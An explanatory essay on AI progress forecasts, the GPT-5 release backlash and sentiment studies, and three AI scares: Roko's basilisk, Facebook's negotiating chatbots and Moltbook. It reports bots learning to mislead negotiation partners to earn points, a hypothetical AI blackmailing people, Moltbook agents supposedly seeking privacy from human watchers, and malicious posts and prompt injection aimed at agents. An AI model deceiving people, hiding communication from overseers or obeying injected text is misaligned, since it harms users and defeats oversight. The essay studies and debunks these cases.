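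In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

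Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. The model therefore underestimated the speed-up, the opposite of the error titotal had complained about, which is more evidence that nobody should trust its precise dates. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2.

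All these scores concern how fast AI is improving and how companies and governments respond. The steps that lead to extinction come later in the scenario, so its good record on coding does not show that a superintelligence would be misaligned or would defeat humanity. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptical forecast, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not have fully automated AI research, superintelligence would not yet exist, and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's estimate already counts against the last prediction, and the deadline for the other two is a year away.

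## The GPT-5 release and the mood of Reddit and Hacker News

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four months after *AI 2027* came out. Enthusiasts had waited more than two years for GPT-5. Within hours many users were complaining, and some were grieving for GPT-4o, the model it replaced. Within days journalists were asking whether AI had stopped improving. The mood on Reddit recovered somewhat after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November.

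Several people have tried to measure the mood of Reddit and Hacker News in this period. Their figures are fairly good evidence that users became more annoyed with AI products, but they are of very little use for estimating how many feared extinction.

### Two years of rumours

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI repeatedly delayed its successor. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the project was straining the company's computing power. Sam Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025 and announced a further delay in April.

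In August 2024, while people were waiting for GPT-5, Altman posted a photograph of strawberries on X, where people believed that "Strawberry" was the code name of a secret model, perhaps GPT-5. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman stokes rumors of new OpenAI foundation model Strawberry* quoted the account @kimmonismus asking, "What other clues do we need?" An anonymous account with a character from the film *Her* as its avatar posted supposed release dates, and Altman replied to it. Some people then wondered whether the account was an unreleased OpenAI model. The dates passed without a release. Business Insider's *The Sam Altman stans are having a meltdown. This sounds familiar* (2024) compared Altman's followers to a pop star's fans, who build theories out of tiny clues. The followers were partly right about Strawberry, which OpenAI released that September as o1, a model that reasons at length before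 it answers.

By January 2025 there was a rumour that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, had suggested that the company might be close to a model that could automate AI research, which would explain why its staff sounded so cheerful on X. Altman told his followers to cut their expectations "100x" and wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (2025). But he had written on his blog the same month that the company knew how to build AGI, so readers could take either statement as the official position.

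The rumours have since become better organised. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) follows a typical leak from "leo", an account with 34,000 followers, to "Chubby" (@kimmonismus), the account that was excited about the strawberries, which has more than 130,000. An investor or chief executive then adds a guess, and other accounts repeat it with siren emojis. After four accounts have repeated a claim from leo, it can look as if four people have confirmed it independently. In August 2026 some users tried to work out the release date of OpenAI's next model using numerology.

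Altman did little to lower expectations for GPT-5. The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the space station that destroys planets in *Star Wars*. He told reporters that he never wanted to have to go back from GPT-5, and compared it to the first iPhone with a high-resolution screen. Field's *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (2025) quotes an X user who wrote that the wait "feels like christmas eve". At the launch, Altman said that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" (quoted in Meer's *The great AI reality check*).

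### The backlash over GPT-4o

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at most tasks. An AI researcher told Krietzberg, for *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), that it was a disappointment only "relative to what people were expecting". At the launch, OpenAI made the reception worse by showing misleading graphs of the model's performance.

The angriest complaints were about OpenAI removing GPT-4o and its other older models from ChatGPT for most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes r/ChatGPT filling with protests, including one with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Others had lost a tool they had built their work around. Within three days of the launch, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch, as Roytburg reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI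 ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and coded what it said about losing GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work, and 6 percent did both. Many users also objected to having no choice, which Lai argues turned private disappointment into a campaign about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, or nearly four posts each, and people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The study therefore shows what the protesters wanted, but not how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users agreed with them.

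The feeling extended beyond English speakers and OpenAI's customers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart". A few days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models.

OpenAI ended access to GPT-4o in February 2026, and users protested again, calling its successors cold and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether later models had lost empathy and concluded that they had not. It also mentions a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attentive can lead its users to fight against its removal. This bears on the extinction argument, in which a system resists being switched off, because thousands of people demanded that OpenAI keep GPT-4o running without the model needing to plan it.

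### Reddit before and after the release

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) is the most thorough study of the episode. It covers posts made between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 subreddits about particular AI companies and models. Its dataset contains 668,063 posts, excluding deleted posts and comments, and 68 percent of them came from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI.

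The AI model gpt-oss-120b identified the AI systems mentioned in each post. If a post mentioned only one, the model classified the author's attitude to it as positive, negative or neutral. Questions, jokes and news links counted as neutral unless the author plainly praised or criticised the system. Over the whole period, 38 percent of posts were negative, 20 percent positive and 42 percent neutral.

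To check these labels, three people labeled 150 of the posts themselves. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI model had a weighted F1 score of 0.82 out of 1 against the majority's labels. That score combines the share of posts of each kind that the model found with the share of its labels that were right.

The model labelled more posts as emotional than the human readers did. Its published error rates imply that it labelled 51 of the 150 posts negative, while the majority of readers labelled 42 negative. This inflates the overall level of negativity but should not create a change between two periods. It would make a real change look smaller. The model caught about 95 percent of the negative posts and wrongly labelled about 10 percent of the others as negative, so a true rise of 10 points would appear as about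 8.5.

For each release Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared periods of equal length before and after:

$$\text{change} = \frac{a_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{after}}} - \frac{a_{\text{before}}}{n_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of posts with a given attitude, such as negative, and $n$ is the total number of posts in the same period. For OpenAI, each period lasted 46 days, the second-shortest gap between its releases (the shortest was three days). The GPT-5 comparison therefore runs from late June to late September 2025, with 7,588 posts before the release and 9,106 after it.

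The table gives the changes in percentage points for six releases.

| Release | Positive | Negative | What drove the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | +1.6 | Features shown in the demonstration were missing |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Loss of GPT-4o, worse answers |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 | Complaints about GPT-5 died down |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | The coding agent Claude Code |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | A fault in the model, new usage limits |
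| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Outages and errors |

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release since ChatGPT. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, or about 940 more negative posts than there would have been at the earlier share. After GPT-5.1 the share fell by less than half as much, which the study describes as calming down more than enthusiasm. Some users still complained that OpenAI had given them an imitation of GPT-4o.

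GPT-4o had not been especially popular when it was new. After its release in May 2024, complaints about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest change in any topic in the study. OpenAI had demonstrated a model that could talk, see and be interrupted, but most users could not use these features yet. Fifteen months later, people were begging OpenAI to keep it. A poor first reception is a bad guide to what users will think of a model once they are used to it.

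The study's figures on topics are less reliable than those on attitude. The researchers split the posts into 365 batches, had an AI model list topics for each batch, and scored each post only against its own batch's list. Similar complaints could therefore get different names at different times. After GPT-5, "Hype vs Performance Disappointment" rose by 8.8 points while "Feature Expectation Gap", which is nearly the same complaint, fell by 4.1, so some of the shift may be a change of label.

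### Opposite trends for OpenAI and Anthropic

The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose slowly, from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025. The neutral share fell from about 45 percent to 33 percent, while the positive share hardly moved. The GPT-5 release made the mood worsen faster for a while, and the recovery after GPT-5.1 did not undo the longer decline.

Posts about Anthropic's models, by contrast, became more positive. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the positive share rose from about 20 percent to 35 percent, and the negative share fell from 49 percent to 27 percent. From the week of 20 October 2025, positive posts outnumbered negative ones. The biggest improvement followed the release of Claude 4, when Claude Code became generally available and programmers could give it real work.

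Anthropic's home forum is not friendlier to it. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that posts in the Claude subreddits were more negative about Claude (37 percent) than posts elsewhere (29 percent). The early figures for Anthropic, including the starting point of 49 percent, are shaky because there were only about 11 posts a week in the weeks before Claude 3 came out in 2024.

### Why the study cannot show causes

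Rahimzadeh and colleagues treat their results as correlations. OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o on the same day, so the comparison cannot separate dislike of the new model from anger about losing the old one. A cleaner test would have compared users given only GPT-5 with users given GPT-5 who also kept GPT-4o.

The study also has no control group to show how the mood would have changed without a release. Anthropic released Claude 4.1 two days before GPT-5, and negative posts about Claude rose too, by 6.4 points. If that rise reflected a more negative mood about AI in general, only about 4 points of GPT-5's 10.3-point rise were specific to GPT-5. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit the more probable one that Claude had its own problems, since Anthropic acknowledged a fault in the model in late August and users were angry about new weekly limits.

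Different people may also have been posting. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) found that the number of Reddit posts about AI jumps when companies announce major models. If 40 percent of posts about OpenAI were negative before GPT-5, roughly as the long-term trend implies, the number of posts that were not negative would have barely changed, from about 4,550 before the release to 4,530 after it. The whole shift could then have come from about 1,500 extra complaints, even if no regular user changed their mind.

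The statistical tests assume that posts are independent, but users often post several times and posts arrive in bursts. The average effect across eight OpenAI releases was not statistically significant. The GPT-5 result is much too large to be chance, but it does not show that new OpenAI models generally make people happy or unhappy.

### Counting negative stories on Hacker News

Zach Perkel, who works on AI at Fractal, looked at 24,910 stories that reached Hacker News's top ten between January 2019 and 15 August 2025. He used GPT-5-mini, a small version of the new model, to identify the AI stories and judge their tone, according to FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports that 39 AI stories reached the top ten in the first quarter of 2019, and 337 in the first half of the third quarter of 2025. The share of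 AI stories that were negative rose from 27 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 36 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third, the highest since ChatGPT came out.

Most of that rise happened before July, too early for GPT-5 to explain it, though people have connected the two. Perkel's data end eight days after the launch, so the last figure covers only half a quarter. With 337 stories, a few busy days could move the share by several points.

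Some Hacker News readers objected to the labels themselves. Perkel had described an essay called "LLM Inevitabilism" as "pretty negative". The user rising-sky read it and thought its central question, whether people want the future that AI companies describe, was fair. ryandrake complained that on Hacker News even a polite question counts as negative. Others defended the label, or disliked the essay because it lacked specifics. Since readers disagreed about the one example Perkel singled out, his other labels deserve some suspicion too. Even so, he classified 52 percent of the AI stories as positive.

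Perkel's sample also depends on votes, and Hacker News readers vote for criticism. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach (2026) examined 32,000 posts on all subjects and found that negative ones averaged 35.6 points against 28 overall. The usual way to put this is that negativity earns 27 percent more points, which understates the gap, since the overall average includes the negative posts. If 65 percent of posts are negative, the rest must average

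$$\frac{28 - 0.65 \times 35.6}{0.35} \approx 14$$

so negative posts scored about two and a half times as much as the others. A gap that wide should make one wonder what the classifier was picking up. Many low-scoring posts are people cheerfully announcing their own projects, and such posts might sink for reasons other than their cheerfulness. A few huge hits can also pull up an average.

Dubach tried six classifiers, and all of them found more negative posts than positive ones. He concedes that his own may lean towards the negative. Most of what it marked as negative was technical criticism and complaints about companies, with little abuse. He also concedes that he cannot tell from the data whether criticism attracts votes or controversial subjects attract both criticism and votes. If critical stories get more votes for any reason, the top ten will look gloomier than the stories people submit.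 The site's penalty on heated threads probably has the opposite effect, because it pushes down some of the most contentious stories. Votes are also a poor measure of opinion because an upvote need not mean agreement, as the software company Outerbounds noted in its own analysis of Hacker News.

The longest series, *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026), began as an April Fools' project. easygenes had an AI judge score top posts and their leading comments back to 2010 for "disgruntled AI pessimism", for a total of more than 300,000 judgments. The scores had roughly doubled every year since ChatGPT and reached a record in the spring of 2026. easygenes already felt that the site was becoming unbearably negative when the project began, and does not mention checking the judge against human readers.

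Much of that increase could come from people discussing AI more often. In *How much of Hacker News is AI?* (2026), beekthos found that the share of new stories with the word "AI" in their titles rose from 0.8 percent in January 2022 to a peak of 15.9 percent in February 2026. That is about a twentyfold increase, while doubling every year from ChatGPT's release to April 2026 would produce only about a tenfold one. Unless easygenes's scores adjust for the number of AI stories, they could have risen that much without the average AI story becoming gloomier.

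### Annoyance and fear

These measures don't distinguish a complaint about usage limits from a warning about extinction, and complaints about products are far more common. DeepSeek R1 had the largest rise in negative posts of any release in the Reddit study with enough posts to judge. Many users admired the model but were angry because its servers kept failing. None of the roughly fifty topics that Rahimzadeh and colleagues define for their analysis of releases mentions extinction or losing control of AI.

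Programmers' complaints are similar. The Context's *Why Hacker News Is So Anti-AI* (2026) summarises a thread from that June in which almost nobody denied that AI models are useful. People were tired of reading about AI, thought standards were slipping, and resented cleaning up colleagues' AI-generated code. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) analysed 25,227 reports about AI from the public issue tracker of Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. Most were about settings, logins and reliability, and there was little about wider risks. Because the tracker is for reporting bugs, this does not show that the same developers are unworried elsewhere.

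Some negative comments deny the danger. In the Hacker News thread on Perkel's study, sumeno listed several of Altman's grander statements, including one that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and called them all nonsense from a man with something to sell. A sentiment classifier would mark that comment as strongly negative, even though sumeno was dismissing the extinction argument.

A disappointing release might push annoyance and fear in opposite directions. In a hypothetical sample of 100 posts about AI, 30 complain about products and 6 express fear of extinction. After a bad launch, complaints rise to 40, but the new model seems so ordinary that only 3 posts express fear. The negative share rises from 36 to 43 percent, even though fear has halved. A popular release can have the reverse effect. Programmers liked Claude 4 because it could do more of their work unaided, but that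 ability would have alarmed someone who believed *AI 2027*.

To measure fear, a researcher would have to check each post for something else, such as whether its author thinks AI is too weak or too powerful. None of these studies did that. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys, but surveys reach different people from those who post on Reddit and Hacker News.

### Did GPT-5 show that the warnings were hype?

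Five days after the launch, Futurism called GPT-5 "a bit of a dud" and repeated a suggestion that OpenAI had reached the trough of disillusionment in Gartner's hype cycle. The Week's *GPT-5* reported Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee's view that the launch might have jammed the "AI hype engine". Many people went further, arguing that the companies had promised something close to superintelligence and delivered an upgrade, so AI must have reached a plateau and anyone who feared superintelligence had fallen for marketing.

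This is right about the promises. Altman had encouraged people to expect a great leap, so they had good reason to trust his next forecast less. The release was also some evidence about the technology. By the rule in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, people who would have counted a triumph as evidence for fast progress had to count the disappointment as evidence against it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025.

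But it was weak evidence, partly because OpenAI had released so much in between. Suppose a test score rises from 20 to 80 in two years. If a company releases four models along the way, each adding 15 points, the progress looks less impressive than a single 60-point leap at the end, although the total is the same. Users in August 2025 were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old. The anger about GPT-4o was even weaker evidence of a plateau, since people can miss an old model however good the new one is.

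Critics also tended to treat OpenAI as if it were the whole field. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent, while Grok 4 from Musk's company xAI scored 16 percent, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. This was embarrassing for OpenAI, but Grok 4's higher score suggests that the field was still making progress. Even GPT-5, disappointing as it was, had tripled the score of OpenAI's earlier model o3, which scored only 3 percent that May, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2*.

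By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on the same puzzles. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this result from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. One test could mislead because developers may train their models for it, but coding agents also improved faster than Kokotajlo had expected, and METR put Anthropic's recent progress at about twice its historical rate. Any slowdown people noticed in the summer of 2025 was temporary. There had also been an earlier false alarm. In January 2025, seven months before GPT-5, Nolan described a debate in Silicon Valley over whether AI had hit a limit.

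A real plateau would have made the danger less urgent without showing that superintelligence would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares gave no date in the book they published a month after GPT-5, so a delay would not have contradicted them. Altman had both promoted GPT-5 and signed the extinction statement, and someone who stops trusting his promises can reasonably ignore his warnings too. Hinton and Bengio had promised nothing about GPT-5, and their warnings did not depend on how it turned out.

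In a Hacker News thread copied on the site frontpage, dotdi conceded that progress might be fast in absolute terms but called it "extremely slow compared to the predictions". dotdi wrote that people had been saying half of all programmers would soon be obsolete, and had renewed the forecast every six months since it failed to come true in 2023. Earlier in the thread, fnordpiglet had argued that three years is too short a time to judge a trend that may take decades. Both can be right, because forecasters who keep moving the date deserve less trust about dates, but a prediction that failed in 2023 can still come true later.

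## Three scares with weak evidence: Roko's basilisk, Facebook's chatbots and Moltbook

Anyone who doubted the complaints about GPT-5 could open ChatGPT and try it. Three other AI scares were much harder to check, because they reached most people as a headline, a screenshot or a rumour about a deleted post. Each started with something real that people exaggerated as they passed it on.

### Roko's basilisk

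On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Roko imagined a future superintelligence that aimed to do as much good as possible. Every day without it would cost lives, so it would have a reason to get itself built sooner. It might do this by punishing people who had known it could exist and had not helped build it, since anyone who foresaw the punishment would start helping. The threat could only work on people who had heard of it, so reading the post was supposedly dangerous. Readers named the idea after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a look.

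Most readers reject the argument because punishing people once the AI exists cannot change what they did years earlier. Roko tried to answer this objection with Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, in which an agent can benefit from reliably keeping its threats if others can predict that it will. But nobody in 2010 could predict the choices of a machine that nobody had designed, and a different AI might just as well punish the people who helped. Yudkowsky's theory also recommends ignoring blackmail, because threatening someone who never gives in is pointless. In a comment quoted in the wiki article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky said there was about zero chance that a friendly AI would torture people who had not helped.

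He was less calm in 2010. In a reply quoted by IFLScience, he called Roko an idiot and argued in capitals that only thinking about such blackmail in detail could give an AI a motive to carry it out. He then deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. It looked to outsiders as if LessWrong's founder believed in the basilisk, and the ban stopped users from saying otherwise on the forum. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* attributes much of the myth to this policy, because writers elsewhere had to piece the story together from rumours and partial logs.

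Slate published its version in July 2014 as "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", asking why techno-futurists were "so freaked out". Yudkowsky gave his side on Reddit that August and has called the deletion "a huge mistake", but the story kept spreading. It reached a much larger audience when a shared interest in the basilisk brought Musk and the musician Grimes together, as The Conversation recounts. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book still presents the basilisk as a belief from Yudkowsky's website, although Yudkowsky rejects it.

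Nobody counted how many readers the basilisk frightened in 2010. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had suffered "terrible nightmares". (IFLScience attributes this line to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko.) Editors of RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki, later said that distressed readers had emailed them for help because LessWrong would not discuss the subject. In LessWrong's 2016 reader survey, about 9 percent of the roughly 1,600 people who answered the question said the basilisk had made them anxious. Another 12 percent said it had, but only because they worried about everything. Together, the two groups made up about 330 people, many of whom may have felt only passing unease. Only about 5 percent of respondents thought Roko's argument was correct. A few people were badly frightened, and the deletion probably made things worse for them by suggesting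 that the danger was real.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech published a paper on chatbots that could bargain. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had its own private values for the items and scored points based on what its share was worth to it. The researchers trained the bots on human negotiations, then had them practise against each other using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score.

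The score did not reward good English, so the bots' wording drifted when both kept learning. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one bot might produce "i i can i i i everything else" to mean roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the English intelligible and carried on.

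Reporters described this adjustment as an emergency shutdown. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* repeated a claim that "things got out of hand". It also mentioned that Musk had said days earlier that Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was limited, a quarrel that probably made the story more attractive to editors. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) lists headlines saying that engineers panicked and pulled the plug. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News called the affair an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017).

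The bots also learned to feign interest in items they didn't want, "only to later 'compromise' by conceding it", according to the paper, as quoted by Bold Business. The headlines left this out, although it is more relevant to the extinction argument than the garbled English. The bots learned to mislead because it earned points, without anyone telling them to.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, criticised the coverage in a Facebook post on 31 July, the day excitement peaked. He pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. Facebook itself issued no statement, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017). The Register corrected the story the next day, but some outlets printed the error and the correction together. The Express Tribune's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they started 'chatting'* put Batra's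 harmless explanation of the codewords under that headline, so people who read only the headline would have missed it.

Four years later, posts with pictures of sinister robots were still spreading the claim and getting hundreds of interactions, according to Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021). That was a small audience compared with the story's in 2017.

### Moltbook's plotting agents

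The idea of machines with a secret language returned in 2026. On 28 January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's files, accounts and programs. Every few hours, OpenClaw prompts the model and gives it a file describing its personality. The model then reads the forum and either posts or does nothing.

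Within days some agents seemed to be plotting against their owners. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* describes a post called "The humans are screenshotting us" by the agent eudaemon_0, and a manifesto for the "total purge" of humanity. Other agents proposed an agent-only language, or joined a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism.

On 30 January Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom many programmers follow, called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. He shared screenshots of a post calling for private spaces where humans could not watch, as Business Today (2026) reports. Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". The next day Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) stated, "It's not science fiction." A New York Post headline quoted by Reason (2026) described bots as "plotting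 humanity's downfall".

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, checked the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. On 31 January he reported that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that did not exist. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* repeated his findings under a headline about the "total purge". A scare about machines plotting would have suited MIRI, whose president had co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That Stewart debunked it is evidence against the idea that people who make the extinction argument will use any frightening story.

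Three publications then exaggerated Stewart's correction. An AI agent can still run an account that belongs to someone selling an app, and it can write the advertisement. But MIT Technology Review first reported on 6 February that a human posing as a bot had written the post Karpathy shared. Business Today kept this wording and presented the claim as MIT Technology Review's own discovery. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* called the screenshots fake.

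Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* that eudaemon_0's own user had built the private messaging app it preferred, a more ordinary explanation for the agent's interest in privacy. He thought this showed "excessive AI loyalty" more than rebellion, perhaps with some direct human control. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) analysed timestamps that suggest eudaemon_0 was automated, though its owner could still have told it what to promote. Stewart took a similar view by 6 February, telling the Associated Press (2026) that the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that people had chosen.

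Karpathy also retreated only partly. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he conceded Moltbook was a "dumpster fire" full of spam and scams, and said he had been scared even when running an agent on an isolated computer. But he still thought that connecting so many capable agents was new and that its effects would be hard to predict.

### Who was posting?

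Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz. That average is misleading because Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, as Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* noted. Without those accounts, the average falls to about 59.

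Far fewer agents took part than Moltbook had advertised in its first week. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 distinct agents in data covering the site's first two months. Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, later counted about 185,000 active agents, about 12 percent of the advertised number. These agents had produced more than 4 million posts. Meta still bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

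Counting accounts does not show who decided what they posted. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the timing of 226,938 posts over two weeks. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent by hand will disturb the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

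Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation of about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were classed as autonomous, 54.8 percent were classed as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

These shares are uncertain because CoV can misclassify accounts. If an agent wakes at regular intervals and posts with probability $p$ each time, its CoV is $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups therefore scores 0.71 and is not classed as autonomous, even if no human intervenes. Moltbook also went offline for 44 hours after the security failure. An agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 would score about 1.4, so the outage alone could make a regular agent look human-influenced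 if the analysis included that gap. A person can also write an advertisement and have an agent post it on a regular schedule, which would make the account look autonomous.

Li used the outage as the main check on the method. Owners had to log their agents back in when the site returned, and 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This fits the idea that people were prompting those accounts. But Li also says that the share of autonomous accounts rose to 47.9 percent over the first few days because they needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the explanation for the first six hours.

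The study also traced six viral themes, including claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to the first accounts that posted about them. None was clearly autonomous. Li attributes four themes to people, although an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Complex, attributed only three and said that two others had too little history to judge. The first account to post anti-human material scored 0.88, in the ambiguous range. Li counted that theme as human-driven because such posts fell from 0.43 percent of the total before the outage to 0.06 percent afterwards, but they could also have fallen because moderators removed them or a fashion passed. Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" is therefore too strong, though probably closer to the truth than the headlines about a revolt.

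The viral screenshots from Moltbook were unusual. Even at its height, anti-human material made up only about one post in 230. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,485 posts from the site's first nine days and found 21 times as much pro-human sentiment as anti-human. It also found that 88.8 percent of comments were shallow, with little of the back-and-forth that plotting would require.

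Kahn suggested that an agent might ask for privacy without anyone telling it to because language models are trained on science fiction and on Reddit, where people often move conversations into private messages. Their training data also includes coverage of Facebook's chatbots. Batra told Kahn that Moltbook was "an echo of an echo of an echo". The models were not learning from their time on the forum, so the agents had not learned there that secrecy worked. Facebook's bots, by contrast, had settled on their shorthand because it helped them score points.

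### What was dangerous about the site

Moltbook's main risk was poor security rather than a revolt. Schlicht had an AI write all the code, and the site's database was open to anyone who looked. Wiz found that outsiders could read 35,000 email addresses, private messages and the login keys of every agent. They could also post as any agent or rewrite existing posts. Wiz contacted Schlicht late on 31 January, and the last hole was closed just over three hours later. Nobody can be sure that agents wrote the posts people were sharing before then.

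The agents' owners risked more than their accounts, because many had given OpenClaw access to their passwords, files and email. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI will read, and the AI may follow them as if its owner had given them. Gary Marcus called OpenClaw "a weaponized aerosol" because so many people were giving insecure software full control of their computers.

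*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used an AI model to sort 228,684 posts and judged 18 percent harmful. Most of these were classed as "manipulative", a category that 10a Labs admits may be too broad. A stricter category covered malicious posts, some of which tried to steal passwords or get agents to install untrusted software. It contained 3,378 posts, or about 1.5 percent of the total. That rate is still high for an agent that reads hundreds of posts a day, since even 100 posts chosen at random have about a 78 percent chance of including at least one malicious post. Most attacks needed no clever code. Zhang and colleagues classed 31.9 percent of them as social engineering, which means talking the target into something, and only 3.7 percent as prompt injection.

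These findings also complicate the usual reply that the agents were only role-playing. Alexander imagined a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he recruits a horde and takes over the town, at which point it no longer matters whether he is acting. Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet" because its agents kept founding religions and political movements and then abandoning them. He put this down to the models' limited ability to pursue long tasks. At the time, the best model that many agents used could do tasks that take a person about four hours, and he expected this to double every five months. At that rate, agents would be able to do tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week in about 17 months.

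Batra worried instead that companies might build agents that keep learning by reinforcement while they work with one another, and that these agents could develop private languages for the same reason his bots did. Moltbook was poor evidence that this had happened. Later in 2026, AI companies reported better evidence of misbehavior by agents doing real work.

### Who started the stories and who corrected them

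Technical communities helped to start two of the three scares. The basilisk began on LessWrong, whose founder made it famous by banning discussion of it. Karpathy and Musk gave Moltbook's screenshots more credibility than an anonymous account could have. Only the Facebook story was mainly the work of reporters, who presented a routine change to an experiment as an emergency.

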